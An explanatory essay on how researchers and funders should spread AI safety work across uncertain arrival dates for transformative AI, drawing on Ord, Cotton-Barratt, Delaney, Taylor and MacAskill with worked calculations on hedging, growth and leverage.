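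A plan built around the median arrival date is likely to be badly timed. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but the hazard rates implied by the forecast give only about a 10% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040. A planner who gets everything ready for 2038 will be too late in roughly 40% of futures, and in about half will have had years to spare for something more ambitious.

Planning only for the most likely period is no better. In Kokotajlo's distribution, that period was the next US presidential term, at 35%, so a plan that worked only in that term would probably fail.

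In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord develops the earlier comparison with a town near a volcano. Some experts now think the volcano could erupt within a year, while others say it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, in case it has ten years. A council that planned only for an eruption in year five might have neither an evacuation plan in year one nor the best possible earthworks in year ten.

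### What a five-year project is worth

A rough way to value a project is

P(it matures before arrival) × its value if it matures × *m*,

where *m* adjusts for how much one more person's work changes the result. This depends on how many others are doing the same work. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort might add about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher matters about ten times as much in the smaller group.

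In the essay that Forethought published, Ord uses the example of writing a book. It takes about five years to plan the book, find a publisher, write it, get it printed and wait for it to influence people. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI weren't a concern. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, it keeps 40%.

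The book could still be the better choice even with the second figure. If *m* is the same for both projects, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable as a project that has its effect immediately, compared with 1.25 times using Ord's probabilities. Ord argues that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it.

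The 80% is probably a little too high. A book that starts to influence people in year five has little time to make a difference if AI arrives in year six. Ord is glad to have written an earlier book, *The Precipice*, because many people now working on the biggest risks say it inspired them. But readers need years to change careers and become useful. If a book needs ten years to have its full effect, Ord's own forecast implies only about a 58% chance that it will have that long.

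### The case for favouring early arrival

If AI arrives early, the world will be less prepared and few people will have worked on the problem. Only those working now can help in that case, while people who haven't started yet can help if it arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a calculation. It compares a little extra safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with the same amount aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away. The ratio of their values is the product of three ratios:

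- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival
- how relevant today's work would be in the early case compared with the late one
- how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one

The last ratio comes from the assumption that each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians gave

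0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work on it was still about three times as valuable.

This model assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. If someone increases the total by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been, however long the wait. The advantage of early arrival then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the result is

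0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

which favours late arrival. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

The first ratio has changed a lot since 2015. With the same dividing line of 2035, it is about 0.9 in Ord's present forecast. If nothing else had changed, early arrival would now have the advantage in both models, by about 14 to 1 and 2.7 to 1. But many more people now work on AI that might arrive soon, which reduces the advantage of joining them.

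Other arguments also favor concentrating on early dates. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people can predict the technology and the politics better if AI arrives soon, so they can choose more useful work. It is also easier to switch from a plan for early arrival to one for late arrival than the reverse, because someone who learns that AI is further away has time to make a new plan. And if AI will probably turn out fine, much of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe should then give early dates more weight than their probability alone would suggest.

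### The case for favouring late arrival

Some work becomes much more valuable with time. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and over 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

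A simple condition shows when growth beats the risk of running out of time. If resources grow by a fraction *g* each year and the hazard rate is *h*, waiting another year increases the expected amount available before arrival if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) > 1.

A 20% chance of arrival within five years corresponds to an annual hazard rate of about 4.4%, so growth has to exceed 4.6% a year. For a 60% chance, the hazard rate is about 17% and growth has to exceed 20%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, at 10–25% a year. That whole range is well above 4.6%, but only the top of it exceeds 20%. The condition also doesn't account for crowding, which makes each extra person or dollar less valuable later.

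As early as 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that different kinds of work belong at different times. People are nearsighted about the future, so research on a specific distant risk might address the wrong problem, or later researchers might do it more easily with better tools. Ord thought such research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Four kinds of work are better done early:

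- changing direction, because every year spent going the wrong way is wasted
- training and other self-improvement, because the benefits last longer
- recruiting and fundraising, because they can produce more work later
- research that needs many steps in sequence, because extra people can't do all the steps at once

Ord was least sure about the last of these. Ord's essay relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. It concluded that the next decade should go mainly to building up the effort, with more research on specific risks later. Cotton-Barratt added that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do some of that research early.

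Plans fitted to present conditions will also become outdated. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. Ord thinks that by 2035 other companies might lead, perhaps after a financial bubble has burst. Unemployment might be in double digits, and export controls might have helped China by pushing it to build its own chip industry. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, were less than nine years old when Ord was writing in March 2026.

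Ord therefore advises people to be more open to policies that would be impossible today, less keen on ones tailored to current politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. A warning that makes people look foolish if nothing has happened by 2030 could leave them with less influence when they need it in 2035.

### Money and labour can point to different dates

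A project's leverage is how much good it can do if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. In their note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that people trying to prevent AI from taking control from humanity often judge their leverage only by how far they can reduce the risk, and not also by how good the future would be if they succeeded.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated this second quantity for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, these are their estimates, assuming that AI doesn't take over:

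| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Sudden progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They think China is more likely to lead by 2045, and they expect that would make the future worse. Their estimates of the future's value differ about fivefold for arrival in 2027, but both estimate that the future is 30–50% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, preventing a takeover in 2027 is therefore the better use of effort only if somebody can reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more than they could in 2035.

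Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders may not, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, so they might do better to focus on dates around 2035. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045. Most of their numbers are guesses, and they admit that if they had guessed on another day, a different date could easily have come out best.

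### Hedging and betting

Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. This is different from betting on early arrival, which means acting as if it were certain.

Suppose a foundation has 100 researchers and puts the chance of early arrival at 20%. If each doubling of staff is equally useful in both cases, the best split is 20 researchers on early arrival and 80 on late. If a doubling reduces the risk three times as much in the early case, the weights become 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the best split is about 43 on early arrival and 57 on late. This split is a hedge, because both cases get researchers. Putting all 100 on early arrival would be a bet that leaves nobody working on late arrival, which has an 80% chance.

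One person can't divide a career so finely, and doesn't need to. Even with the same forecast of the arrival date, a researcher's best choice depends on how the field is split. If the field had 70 researchers on early arrival and 30 on late, the next one would do about three times as much good by working on late arrival. If the split were 10 to 90, the next one would do nearly seven times as much good by working on early arrival.

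Ord therefore advises individuals to specialise, while governments and the AI safety community make sure that somebody is covering each plausible date. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Delaney proposes the 30th percentile as a rough overall target, which in Ord's forecast is about 2033. This target allows somewhat for early arrival, but it is still a single date, and Delaney accepts that it is very simplistic.

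Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early arrival. The AI safety community already hedges strongly against it and may have started to bet on it.

Fear of regret can distort these choices. Suppose a book is worth 10 if it matures before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 4 either way. With a 60% chance that AI arrives first, both are worth 4 on average. An author who chose the book would be 4 worse off if AI came early, and one who chose the quick project would be 6 worse off if it came late. In the interview, Ord says people dwell on the first kind of regret, spending years on something suddenly obsolete, but that feeling like a "chump" doesn't make the decision wrong. Cotton-Barratt noticed that a similar fear put people off preparing for early arrival, because twenty years of work on something with a 1% chance will usually look wasted.

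### Where the disagreement lies

People who agree that the date is uncertain can still disagree about what to do, partly because they assign different probabilities. In April, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026) raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI, a more demanding threshold, by early 2029.

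They can also disagree about how much early work achieves. This is how many times more valuable than a quick project Ord's book would have to be:

| Chance of arrival within five years | If *m* is the same for both | If *m* is three times as high for the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Changing the probability from 20% to 60% doubles the threshold, while tripling *m* triples it.

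*Timelines to what?* gives the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then raise the person's yearly impact by 40% until the end of 2036. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, both options have the same impact. When arrival is spread over many possible dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

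The essay then replaces the arrival date with the dates of the decisions that will shape AI's effects, some of which will come after arrival. Greenblatt estimated that 15% of these decisions' importance falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. Skipping the degree scores 15 + 45 = 60, and taking it scores 45 × 1.4 = 63. But if work has three times the leverage in futures where the important decisions come before 2029, skipping the degree scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, compared with 63 for taking it.

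A multiplier of only 1.2 would have produced a tie. The figure of three comes from a 2024 internal survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which asked a slightly different question, and by the essay's own account the figure could be completely wrong. Cotton-Barratt found similar uncertainty in 2015. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and switching from one researcher's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion.

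The right choice for the next person also depends on what everyone else is doing, which is poorly known. Ord suspects that the AI safety community puts too little effort into projects that need five years or more, but says it is hard to see the full range of the community's work. *Timelines to what?* expresses doubt that the present division is far wrong. Delaney suggests counting how many people are working towards each date. Such a count would help to settle the disagreement without a forecast of when AI will arrive.
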